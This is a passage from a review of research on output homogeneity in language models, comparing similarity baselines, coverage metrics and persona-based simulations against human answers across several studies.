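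In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared people with models under different conditioning prompts. They simulated participants with open models of 7 billion parameters, giving each participant a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. For comparison, they tried adding unrelated text to the prompt, adding the same kind of text in scrambled order, and using higher temperatures with no added text.

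In one task, each participant twice gave the colour they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". People chose from 88 colours on a screen, and models wrote colour codes. Murthy and colleagues compared the difference between a participant's own two choices with the average difference between participants. This is close to comparing W with B, but uses distances between colours instead of similarities. Their diversity score for a word is

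$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where S is the set of participants and ΔE is the perceived distance between colours. Suppose one participant's two choices are 20 units apart, while different participants' choices are 40 units apart on average. That participant contributes 20/√2, or about 14.1. If the two distances are equal, the contribution is zero, because the whole group varies no more than one person answering twice. The average over 199 words was 15.82 for people, and no model reached it.

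The other task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a group of participants held more than one concept of each word. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower than people in both categories, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. A few models without preference training reached the human level.

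Unrelated and scrambled text increased diversity more than personas did. This supports the view that the personas changed little, but it also shows that a diversity score can rise for reasons other than simulating different people. Preference training reduced diversity, though on the colour task it was associated with a score only about 0.5 lower, which is small compared with the human score of 15.82. All the models were small by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in today's leading systems.

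The texts from which models learn provide another comparison. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, define *generative monoculture* as a narrower spread in a model's output than in its source data:

$$\text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{gen}}) < \text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{src}})$$

Here P_gen is the distribution of generated texts and P_src is the distribution of human-written source texts. The function h extracts one attribute, such as how positive a review is, and dispersion can be any suitable measure of spread, such as entropy. The definition specifies both the attribute that has narrowed and the source texts used as the baseline.

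Wu and colleagues collected Goodreads reviews of 742 books and had several models review the same books. They scored sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average for a book's human reviews ranged across the whole scale, while the averages for Llama-2-chat were mostly above 0.85. The model was positive about almost every book, so its reviews were similar across books and also differed from the human reviews. One version of the prompt asked for a review in the voice of one of ten particular people. Wu and colleagues conclude that neither this kind of prompt nor changes to sampling were enough to solve the problem.

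Developers rarely disclose their training data, so Wu and colleagues had to assume that it included the Goodreads reviews. Even if it did, narrower output is not always worse. GPT-4's programs used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers' solutions to the same problems, but the models also produced correct and efficient code more often. Anyone who calls the narrowing a harm therefore needs a reason to value the lost variety.

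### Why the narrowing would matter

Jiang and colleagues worry about similar answers mainly because so many people use these systems. A single writer loses little if a model suggests comparing time to a river, but the same suggestion made to millions of people could make their writing more alike. In Infinity-Chat, 58 percent of the queries asked for creative content and 15 percent for help with brainstorming, so people do use models for ideas. Jiang and colleagues consider the river metaphor Western-centric and worry that such defaults could crowd out other traditions. They cite earlier research on how people's writing and thinking changed after chatbots spread, but their own experiment measured only what the models wrote.

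Similarity between models makes the problem harder to avoid. Parikh argues that someone who asks three assistants for ideas is in effect drawing three times from nearly the same distribution, rather than getting the three independent opinions they may expect. The same applies to developers who combine the outputs of several models to get more varied training data. Wu and colleagues warn that similar code could spread the same security flaws across many companies.

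The concern about pluralism is that some views may never appear. A student who asks about a controversial book and receives only praise could miss the strongest criticisms of it. The student could ask for a negative review, but would first have to know there was a serious case against the book. Default collapse can therefore narrow what people read even when the model is steerable. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that users should not have to find the right sampling settings to get varied answers.

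The same lack of variety can mislead researchers who simulate survey respondents. Murthy and colleagues' results suggest that giving each respondent a different biography may not prevent the problem.

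## The view that most of the similarity comes from answering the same question

Schaeffer and colleagues measured nearly the same similarity within single models as Jiang and colleagues did, but they dispute what it shows. They argue that homogeneity is relative, so a similarity score of 0.8 means little until we know what varied answers to the same question would score. Two people who want different things for the empty lot will both write a few sentences about a lot, a school and a town, so their answers will be fairly similar even though they disagree. Schaeffer and colleagues think much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in this way. They claim only that the published evidence leaves open whether models' answers are varied.

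### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 open-weight models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who repeated the original comparison using pairs of answers to unrelated questions. The median cosine was about 0.11, and only one pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8. This is weak evidence that 0.8 is a demanding threshold, because any person or model who stays on topic will beat that baseline. One of the unrelated pairs might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. In their October revision, Jiang and colleagues call the unrelated pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale".

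A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same question, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The similarity of such pairs is the *floor*. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it in two ways, using the original study's embedding model.

The first method was clustering. For each of 50 Infinity-Chat prompts, an algorithm looked for dense groups among the answers' embeddings, and the researchers kept only pairs of answers from different groups. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.723. On 34 of the prompts, the algorithm found too few groups, found too many, or left most answers out, so the researchers switched to a method that always makes five groups. Forcing a split doesn't seem to have raised the median by separating answers that share an idea. The 16 prompts that didn't need the second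 method had a slightly higher median, 0.737, and making three or eight groups instead of five changed the overall median only to 0.715 or 0.728.

Clustering is circular because the same embeddings define the groups and supply the similarity scores. For the second method, the language model Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the answers, read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer one core idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703. The two methods give different numbers of ideas but nearly the same similarity floor.

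| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different clusters (50 prompts) | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same question, different labelled ideas (15 prompts) | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same question and same model, min-p sampling | not reported | 61.2% |

Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 and still express different ideas. The meaning of that score also depends on the question, since under clustering the floor was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts. Even without a threshold, cosine is a modest guide to shared ideas. A pair of answers that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that doesn't about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

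### What remains above the floor

The effect remains under the stricter baseline. The 61.2 percent in the last row is 1.9 times the share for different clusters and 3.1 times the share for different labelled ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it appeared under the original baseline.

These ratios are rough. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2 percent as a share of pairs, but the accompanying chart concerns averages over a model's answers to a query. Each of their pairs also comes from a single model, while most of the different-idea pairs join two different models from a pool of 43. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a single model's habits of phrasing.

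Pairs of answers from two different models are better compared with the averages of 0.71 to 0.82 that Jiang and colleagues reported between models. The lowest of these averages is level with the floor, and the highest is about 0.1 above it. The floor therefore weakens the claim that models agree with one another more than it weakens the claim that each model repeats itself.

Their finding that the 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight of the 25 models also lacks a baseline. If no model's answers resembled another's, the count would be one. If the model made no difference to the answers, the count would be about 22, the same as for 50 answers picked at random. Eight is closer to one, but nobody has worked out what count to expect from 25 varied writers answering the same question.

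The floor could be too high because it comes from model answers. If chat models share a typical length, tone and way of opening a reply, those habits make answers with different ideas look more alike, and the floor then includes some of the homogeneity. Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether style has an effect when the questions differ. Unrelated answers from one model had a median similarity of 0.111, against 0.109 for unrelated answers from different models, so style alone adds almost nothing. Style could still matter among answers to the same question, but measuring how much would require human answers. The researchers tried to collect some for three prompts but did not use them, because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

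### The metaphors about time

Jiang and colleagues saw river and weaver clusters among metaphors about time. To check these clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 mostly newer models. They then had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to, in the new set and in 2,150 of the original answers, so the test uses no embeddings.

| | New answers | Original answers |
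|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | sculptor, 18.4% | thief, 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Different comparisons found | 37 | 144 |

The shares for the new answers add up to more than 100 percent because some answers contained several metaphors. In both sets, one comparison is far more common than the others, many of which are rare. The weaver is one of the rare ones, and in the original answers it isn't the second most common.

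The original plot could suggest two clusters because two dimensions leave out most of the variation. For the 43 models' answers, they keep only 18 or 19 percent of it. Clustering the fuller embeddings of those answers gave 4 to 44 groups, depending on the method, though a few deliberately coarse settings gave two. These counts are weak evidence, and the labels are better evidence of which ideas the answers contain.

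This reanalysis disputes how the answers were described, but not that they are concentrated. Nine in ten answers use the same metaphor, which is more uniform than two sizeable clusters would be, so the result should not reassure anyone worried about homogenisation. The description does affect the choice of remedy. If models had only two metaphors available, no prompt could produce a third. But rarer metaphors already appear in reply to the plain request, so a better prompt might produce them more often, and Schaeffer and colleagues went on to test several rewordings.

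The less common comparisons come from fewer models than their number suggests. In the new set, 132 answers, all from five of the 15 models, offered several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those answers. In the original set, 66 of the 144 comparisons came from a single model that answered with brainstorming lists. The labels therefore show that the pool as a whole contains alternatives, but not that each model would ever offer them.

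Answers about time are also unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics before collecting any answers, and labelled a sample of 100 answers per topic twice. The most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the answers about time, but only 23 percent of those about nature. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that favours the comparison may accurately reflect human writing.

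In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the plot more carefully, writing of "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", and they present changes to training as one part of a broader solution.

### How the verdict depends on the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) generalize the argument about baselines in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They studied how often models agree on multiple-choice questions. To call the agreement excessive, a researcher needs a *null model*, a description of how often independent models would agree anyway.

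Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their successes are independent, both are right on 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent, so their right-or-wrong results match on 68 percent. Now suppose that both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and that each gets 60 percent of the hard half right, independently of the other. Their results then match on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52 percent of the hard half and on 76 percent of the whole test. The extra 8 points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions, though they could be mistaken for evidence that the models work in similar ways.

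Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the null model with a formula from educational testing. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where θ is the model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, a is how strongly success depends on ability, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They subtracted this prediction from what each model actually did, then checked whether the leftovers still moved together from one model to another. The data covered 72 models on one benchmark and 451 on a second. Earlier methods, which ignored difficulty, had found strong correlations between models. With difficulty in the formula most of these became much weaker, and some turned slightly negative.

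This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlations were no larger than noise, but the correlations reappeared as they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample fails on the same questions, the formula counts those questions as hard and no correlation remains, so monoculture is hardest to detect when the whole sample shares it.

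Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the null model specifies exactly which models get each question right. They recommend deciding on theoretical grounds which sources of agreement to treat as expected, repeating the analysis with several reasonable null models, and investigating any differences. In a further analysis of the larger benchmark, they found that models grouped by family and developer more than by subject skills, which they took as evidence of some monoculture.

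They don't say what null model would suit free text, but the floor has the same two difficulties. The first is that dividing the ideas more finely tends to raise the floor, because some pairs that shared an idea become different-idea pairs. If every answer counts as its own idea, the floor equals the average similarity of all the answers, and no convergence can show up. The second is that the floor depends on the pool of answers. If every answer in the pool uses the river, the only different-idea pairs come from splitting the river into smaller categories.

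### When models get the start of a story

*Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a class project by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, suggests that the result also depends on how much the prompt supplies. The researchers took 100 writing prompts from Reddit, each with up to ten stories by human users, and had four models write stories for them. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones. They then gave the models the first halves of 100 other human stories and asked for the rest. This time, the similarities among the models' texts overlapped completely with those among the human texts. Giving the models 30 or 70 percent of each story instead of half made little difference.

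Ghods and colleagues call this a "cold-start problem", meaning that a model given little context starts from the same place each time, while human writers start from different places. The experiment can't establish this, because it changed how varied the inputs were as well as how much context they gave. In the first part, many stories answered one prompt. In the second, each continuation followed a different opening, so the human writers had already supplied much of the variety. A model that gave every story the same kind of ending might still have produced a varied set.

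Sentiment did show such a pattern. The models' stories leaned towards positive sentiment in both parts, while about 30 percent of the human stories were negative. The embedding scores for the continuations did not reflect this difference. According to a note on the paper, the results reveal more about flaws in the similarity metrics than about homogenisation. Half a story also gives a model far more context than a one-line persona, so a model that produces varied answers with one may not do so with the other.

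### The reply from human answers

Supporters of the first view can point out that some of their evidence needs no similarity threshold. The labels found the river in 90 percent of the original answers, and Parikh's one-word census compared words directly. They can also now answer the complaint that nobody had compared models with people on the same questions. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most with about three answers by different volunteers. Twenty-three open-weight models answered each prompt 50 times. In the embedding space that Jiang and colleagues had used, the average similarities were:

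- 0.657 between different people
- 0.750 between different models
- 0.857 between repeated answers from one model

The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, because nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times afresh. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's by 0.093, a little under half the gap between different people and a single model. This held in 12 of the 13 languages, but in Basque people's answers were more alike. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models, and their similarity was low because those models' writing broke down outside English.

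The human figure of 0.657 is also below the floor of 0.70 to 0.72, even though some of the people must have had ideas in common. This is only weak evidence that a shared model style raises the floor, because the prompts and languages differ.

Answer length also complicates the comparison, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and different people barely changed, falling from 0.143 to 0.134 in a second embedding space. They did not repeat this check for the comparison between different models and different people. With that reservation, their result is the best evidence so far against the view that the question explains most of the similarity, because people answering the same question were less alike than models were.

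### A floor for cross-prompt scores

The same reasoning applies when the conditioning prompt varies. Comparing B with zero, or with answers to unrelated questions, repeats the original mistake. A better comparison places B between two values for the question at hand. One is the floor F, here the mean similarity of answers that come from different conditioning prompts and express different ideas. The other is S, the mean similarity of answers that come from different conditioning prompts and share an idea. If p is the share of cross-prompt pairs that share an idea, then

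$$B = pS + (1-p)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{B-F}{S-F}$$

In the invented example of the empty lot, the farmer and the nurse both want a garden and the shopkeeper wants a market. The two comparisons with the shopkeeper score 0.74 and 0.77, so F, their average, is 0.755. The farmer and the nurse score 0.80, which is S. B, the average of all three scores, is 0.77, so p is 0.015 / 0.045, or one third. This is correct, since one of the three pairs of personas shares an idea. With these answers, B could hardly have been lower than 0.755, so 0.77 is not as high as it may sound.

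The result depends on what counts as the same idea. If the nurse's garden counts as a different proposal because it has benches, no two personas agree and the floor rises to 0.77, which equals B. Small errors also matter when F and S are close. If the estimate of F were 0.745 instead of 0.755, the formula would give a p of 0.45.

When someone has labelled the very answers under test, p is a simple count and the formula adds nothing. It is useful for estimating p in a large set of unlabelled answers, with F and S from a smaller labelled pool. To build that pool for a new question, a researcher can proceed as follows:

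1. Collect answers from several models, and from people if possible, under a range of conditioning prompts. A pool from the tested model alone may contain too few ideas to provide a floor.
2. Decide what counts as a different idea before looking at any scores. For the town's decision, "garden" and "market" may be enough. A landscape architect would need finer distinctions.
3. Have people, or a model that wrote none of the answers, label the ideas from the text alone, and check a sample by hand.
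4. Calculate F and S with the same embedding model as B, using answers of similar length and format to those under test.
5. Repeat the calculation with coarser and finer labels, and report the range.

If the pool still contains almost no different ideas, the researcher can request them directly, for instance by asking the model to argue for a garden, a market and a car park under each persona. The resulting floor shows how similar the answers would be if the personas did disagree.

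*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) offers a baseline that requires no labels. It compares one model's story with another model's stories for the three other prompts in the collection that are most similar to the original. For the empty lot, these might be questions about a disused car park or a vacant shop. This is much stricter than pairing unrelated questions, but two questions with similar wording may still call for different kinds of answer. The baseline will also usually be lower than the floor because the answers are to different questions, so a value of B well above the baseline could mean only that every persona was talking about the same lot.

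## The view that spread must be measured against human answers

The first two views disagree about how much similarity to expect, but both mainly compare a model's answers with one another. Other researchers object that answers can be far apart just because they are bad. Suppose a model answered the question about the empty lot with a soup recipe, a line of verse and a tax rule. These answers would have a cosine similarity of about 0.11, roughly the same as the unrelated pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues measured. The coverability score would be 0.89, nearly four times the 0.23 for the farmer, the nurse and the shopkeeper, although none of the answers is a proposal for the lot. In Davey and colleagues' study, the broken writing of two very small models likewise counted as variety.

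On this third view, we should measure coverage, the share of human answers that have a model answer close by. Nonsense answers don't increase coverage because they are far from everything, including what people write.

### How nearest-neighbour coverage works

Coverage needs a rule for what counts as close. A common rule comes from image generation, where Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, used it to compare generated images with real ones. Applied to text, it has four steps:

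1. Turn the human answers and the model's answers into embeddings with the same embedding model.
2. For each human answer, find its k-th nearest neighbour among the other human answers. The distance to that neighbour is the radius.
3. Draw a ball with this radius around the human answer.
4. Count the balls that contain at least one model answer, and divide by the number of human answers.

With N human answers $x_i$, model answers $y_j$ and radii $r_k(x_i)$, this is

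$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_j \|y_j - x_i\| \le r_k(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two answers is 2(1 − s), where s is their cosine similarity, so the nearest answer is also the one with the highest cosine.

In a simplified example, five people's answers lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, and k is 1. The first four answers each have a radius of 1, and the answer at 10 has a radius of 7. A model that answers at 1.5 and 40 covers the people at 1 and 2, so its coverage is 2/5. If its second answer moves from 40 to 9, the model also covers the person at 10, and coverage rises to 3/5. But the distance between the model's two answers falls from 38.5 to 7.5, so a score based only on this distance would show a loss of diversity.

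Drawing the balls around human answers matters. An earlier measure, recall, counts the real images inside balls drawn around the generated ones. Naeem and colleagues object that generators produce many unrealistic but varied images. These images lie far apart, so the balls around them are large and contain real images that don't resemble them. When they added a generator's most atypical images to two test sets, recall rose by 11 and 15 percent, while coverage rose by less than 2 percent.

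Even a perfect model would usually miss some people. Suppose that people and the model draw their answers from the same distribution. Take one human answer and rank all the others, human and model, by their distance from it. The ball contains no model answer only if the k nearest answers are all human. When the two samples are equally large, each of those k answers is human about half the time, so the expected coverage is about $1 - 1/2^k$, which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.97 for k = 5. For N human answers and M model answers, Naeem and colleagues derive the exact value:

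$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

With 1,000 human answers, 100 model answers and k = 5, this gives 0.38. Even a perfect model could therefore have a coverage of 0.38 because its sample is small. To check whether low coverage comes from the model or from the sample size, a researcher can set aside a *held-out human sample*, a second set of human answers as large as the model's, and calculate its coverage in the same way.

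### What models leave out by default

Yang, Wenger and So, in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, made this comparison on three tasks: suggesting uses for a rope, listing ten words as different in meaning as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. They split the human answers into a reference set H and a held-out sample, each the same size as the set of model answers M. Each set contained 2,000 answers for the rope and fan fiction tasks, and 500 for the word-list task. They repeated the calculation with 50 random splits of the human answers.

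They used a single radius ε for every human answer, the median distance to the 15th nearest neighbour. If d is the distance from an answer to the nearest member of a set, their two measures are

$$\text{LLM-Cov} = \frac{|\{h \in H : d(h,M) \le \varepsilon\}|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{IBR} = \frac{|\{m \in M : d(m,H) \le \varepsilon\}|}{|M|}$$

LLM coverage (LLM-Cov) is the share of human answers that have a model answer nearby. The in-boundary rate (IBR) is the share of model answers that have a human answer nearby. In the paper's example, four people each suggest one use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. The model's answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its lasso answer matches two of the human answers and its swing answer matches one, so LLM-Cov is 3/4. Nobody suggested a lash, so IBR is 2/3.

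| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Coverage, all models | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.467 |
| Coverage, held-out people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, all models | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.966 |
| In-boundary rate, held-out people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

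Every model covered fewer human answers than the held-out people did, on every task and at both temperatures. The models' answers were also more likely than people's to have a human answer nearby, so nonsense answers don't explain the low coverage. The models kept to the more typical part of the human range. Yang and colleagues ranked the human answers from most typical to most isolated. On the word lists, the best model reached 75 percent as many human answers as the held-out people did overall, but only 24 percent as many among the most isolated 30 percent.

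Raising the temperature more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks, but more answers then fell outside the human range. Coverage also rose when the researchers pooled the answers of all five models at both temperatures. The pool contained ten times as many answers as the held-out people had given, but its coverage reached only 89 percent of the human level on the word lists, 84 percent on the rope uses and 79 percent on the fan fiction.

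The study also tested whether the distance between a model's answers predicts its coverage. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation between mean pairwise cosine distance and coverage relative to people was 0.69 for rope uses, 0.66 for word lists and 0.35 for fan fiction. With two other embedding models, the correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. A score like 1 − B may be a fair guide to coverage when the answers are sensible, as nearly all of these were, but it is likely to be a worse guide when some models produce nonsense.

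The size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on the radius. For rope uses, the models' average coverage was 21 percent of the human level with a small radius (the 25th percentile of neighbour distances), 40 percent with the median, and 76 percent with a large radius (the 90th percentile). On average, the models covered less than people at every radius and with all three embedding models, so the direction of the result is well supported, but a figure such as 40 percent is meaningful only when the radius is given.

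To find out how similar matched answers are, Yang and colleagues sampled 100 human answers per task and paired each with its nearest model answer and its nearest held-out human answer. Two people and two language models judged the 600 pairs without knowing where the answers came from or how close their embeddings were. For the rope task, the judges found clearly similar uses in 77 percent of covered human-model pairs and 23 percent of uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they found clearly similar events in 32 percent of covered pairs and 11 percent of uncovered pairs. A covered rope answer therefore usually shares an idea with its match, while a covered story may share little beyond a theme or a setting.

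Another weakness of the fan fiction comparison is that the models wrote complete short stories, while the human texts came from a fan fiction website and weren't written in response to the researchers' prompt. Part of the gap may reflect this difference. The choice of characters also seems to have played a part, since 60 percent of the human texts that the best model missed named a Harry Potter character, compared with 89 percent of those it reached, and the missed texts more often included characters from outside the books.

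None of these models received a persona, so the results show what models leave out when everyone gives them the same prompt. A varied set of conditioning prompts might recover some of what is missing.

### A population of personas

Xiao and colleagues did give their models personas. They drew 2,000 combinations of the 26 attributes and removed those with missing or contradictory details, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left the 1,144 personas. Each of eight models played every persona. Most were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and four had extra training for role play. As each persona, a model filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times.

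Measuring coverage with the questionnaire doesn't require text embeddings, because a persona's 44 ratings are already a list of numbers. The human reference was 2,058 Americans who had answered the same items. Coverage alone can mislead, so Xiao and colleagues added measures of evenness and dimensionality. In their illustration, points along a single line covered 89 percent of a human population that spread in every direction.

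For evenness they used the *Hopkins statistic*, which compares two kinds of distance:

$$H = \frac{\sum_t d(z_t, X)}{\sum_t d(z_t, X) + \sum_t d(x_t, X)}$$

Here X is the set of personas' answers, the $z_t$ are random points in the same region, the $x_t$ are personas picked at random, and d is the distance to the nearest other persona. If the personas form tight clusters, each is close to another persona while most random points are far from any of them, so H approaches 1. If they are scattered at random, the two distances are about equal and H is about 0.5.

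*Local dimensionality* estimates how many independent directions the differences between neighbouring personas take. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, four times as many if they fill a plane, and $2^D$ times as many in D dimensions. The estimate for one persona uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its k nearest neighbours:

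$$\hat{D} = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{r_k}{r_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

The table gives the personality results for four of the models. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level assigned to a persona (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score for that trait on the questionnaire.

| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimensionality | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
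| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 |

The human coverage of 1.00 comes from comparing the reference set with itself, so it is too high a target for any new sample. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage of the eight, but its personas differed in only about half as many directions as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, had the most varied population and the one closest to random scatter, but it covered only 6 percent of the human neighbourhoods, the lowest of the eight. Its personas answered in many different ways, most of them unlike any American in the reference set. This is the clearest evidence for the third view, because measuring spread alone would have ranked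 this model first.

CoSER-Llama-8B is the clearest example of persona collapse. It chose the neutral rating for 84 percent of its answers, so most of its personas ended up in a few tight clusters. Its ratings of the moral dilemmas, however, were the most varied of any model's, while Qwen3-4B gave the same rating under every persona on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. A model's result on one task therefore poorly predicts its result on another. The moral dilemmas also had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether CoSER-Llama-8B's variety there resembles that of people or that of MiniMax-M2-Her.

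The models' coverage rose slowly as the number of personas grew from 50 to 1,100, but it stayed far below the human level. Extra role-play training lowered coverage in the two model families where the researchers could compare models before and after, from 0.47 to 0.16 in one and from 0.64 to 0.38 in the other.

The self-introductions suggest another reason not to rely on variety alone. MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions had the highest local dimensionality. But when Xiao and colleagues compared the three introductions for each persona on seven features of language, such as vocabulary and hedging, only 17 percent of the variation came from differences between personas. The rest came from differences among repeated attempts at the same persona. The model often acted out a scene, such as someone counting seedlings, instead of describing the character. Qwen3-4B was the most consistent, with 51 percent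 of the variation between personas, but 14 percent of its introductions opened with the same sentence pattern.

Xiao and colleagues also report a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. They measured the gap between personas with high and low levels of a trait using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B's was 13.7. These models achieved high fidelity by pushing the high-trait and low-trait personas to opposite ends of the scale.

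The paper compares these figures with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people, and treats 2 as "huge". That comparison is too harsh, because the personas were grouped by the same trait that the questionnaire measures. If a trait follows a bell curve and people are sorted into thirds by their own scores, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4.1. Qwen3-4B's 4.2 is therefore unremarkable, though 13.7 is still extreme. The trade-off also concerns this exaggeration more than coverage, since Qwen3-32B had the highest fidelity and the second-highest coverage, and MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest of both.

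### Book reviews written by personas

Personas did much better in a study that counted topics. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared models' book reviews with reviews from Goodreads. For each book, the study embedded every sentence of 1,000 human reviews and grouped similar sentences into topics, such as how long the author takes to write. A model covered a topic if at least one of its sentences fell into that group. The models wrote reviews using a plain prompt, the same prompt at a higher temperature, and 300 personas, with one review per persona.

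They then looked at whole reviews. They counted the sentences on each topic in each review, and sorted human reviews with similar counts into five groups, which they call perspectives.

| | Topics, plain prompt | Topics, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% | 98% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 92% | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 66% | 36% | 50% |
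| OLMo2 1B | 73% | 76% | 43% | 40% |

The 98 percent for Gemini 2.5 is strong evidence against the claim that personas change little. The plain prompt serves as a control, and the personas brought in nearly all the human topics it had missed. But the effect depends on the model. For the small OLMo2 model, a higher temperature did more than personas, raising topic coverage to 84 percent.

Held-out human reviews covered 98 percent of the perspectives, while Gemini 2.5's persona reviews covered 34 percent, or fewer than two of the five groups for a typical book. Together, the personas mentioned almost every topic that people mention, but they combined the topics in only a few ways. Some of this gap could come from review length. The profiles count sentences, so if a model's reviews are all about equally long, they may fall into the same group even when their content varies.

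This distinction helps reconcile the result with persona collapse. A personality profile is a combination of 44 answers, so it is more like a whole review than a single topic. A set of personas could use every rating on every item and still miss most of the combinations found in real people. In the empty lot example, the personas might together mention cost, noise, shade and parking, without any of them wanting a market because it would pay for the trees.

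### Coverage of viewpoints

Embeddings don't show whether people would recognise their own views in a model's response. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people directly. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions about politics and values. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of the questions, rated how well eight models' responses represented their own view, and voted on statements by other participants. People who agreed and disagreed with the same statements formed a viewpoint group. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it is at least 4 out of 5, and the response's score is the share of viewpoints it covers.

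A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. A response that represented only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the viewpoints by popularity would raise the score to 0.66, because 61 percent of participants held the first view and about 5 percent held the second. Weighting therefore shifts the reward from including minority viewpoints to satisfying more people.

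The eight models' average scores, adjusted for differences between questions, ranged from 0.35 to about 0.42. Representing exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to 0.69, so the models' responses represented partly different groups. On the weighted score, all but one model did worse than a hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on each question. The models therefore often failed to satisfy that group, perhaps because people who share a view still disagree about whether a response represents it.

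OvertonBench measures how many views a single response contains, and it doesn't use personas. To test personas, a researcher could pool the personas' responses the way the eight models' responses were pooled, then count how many viewpoint groups find at least one response that represents them.

### How much the reference decides

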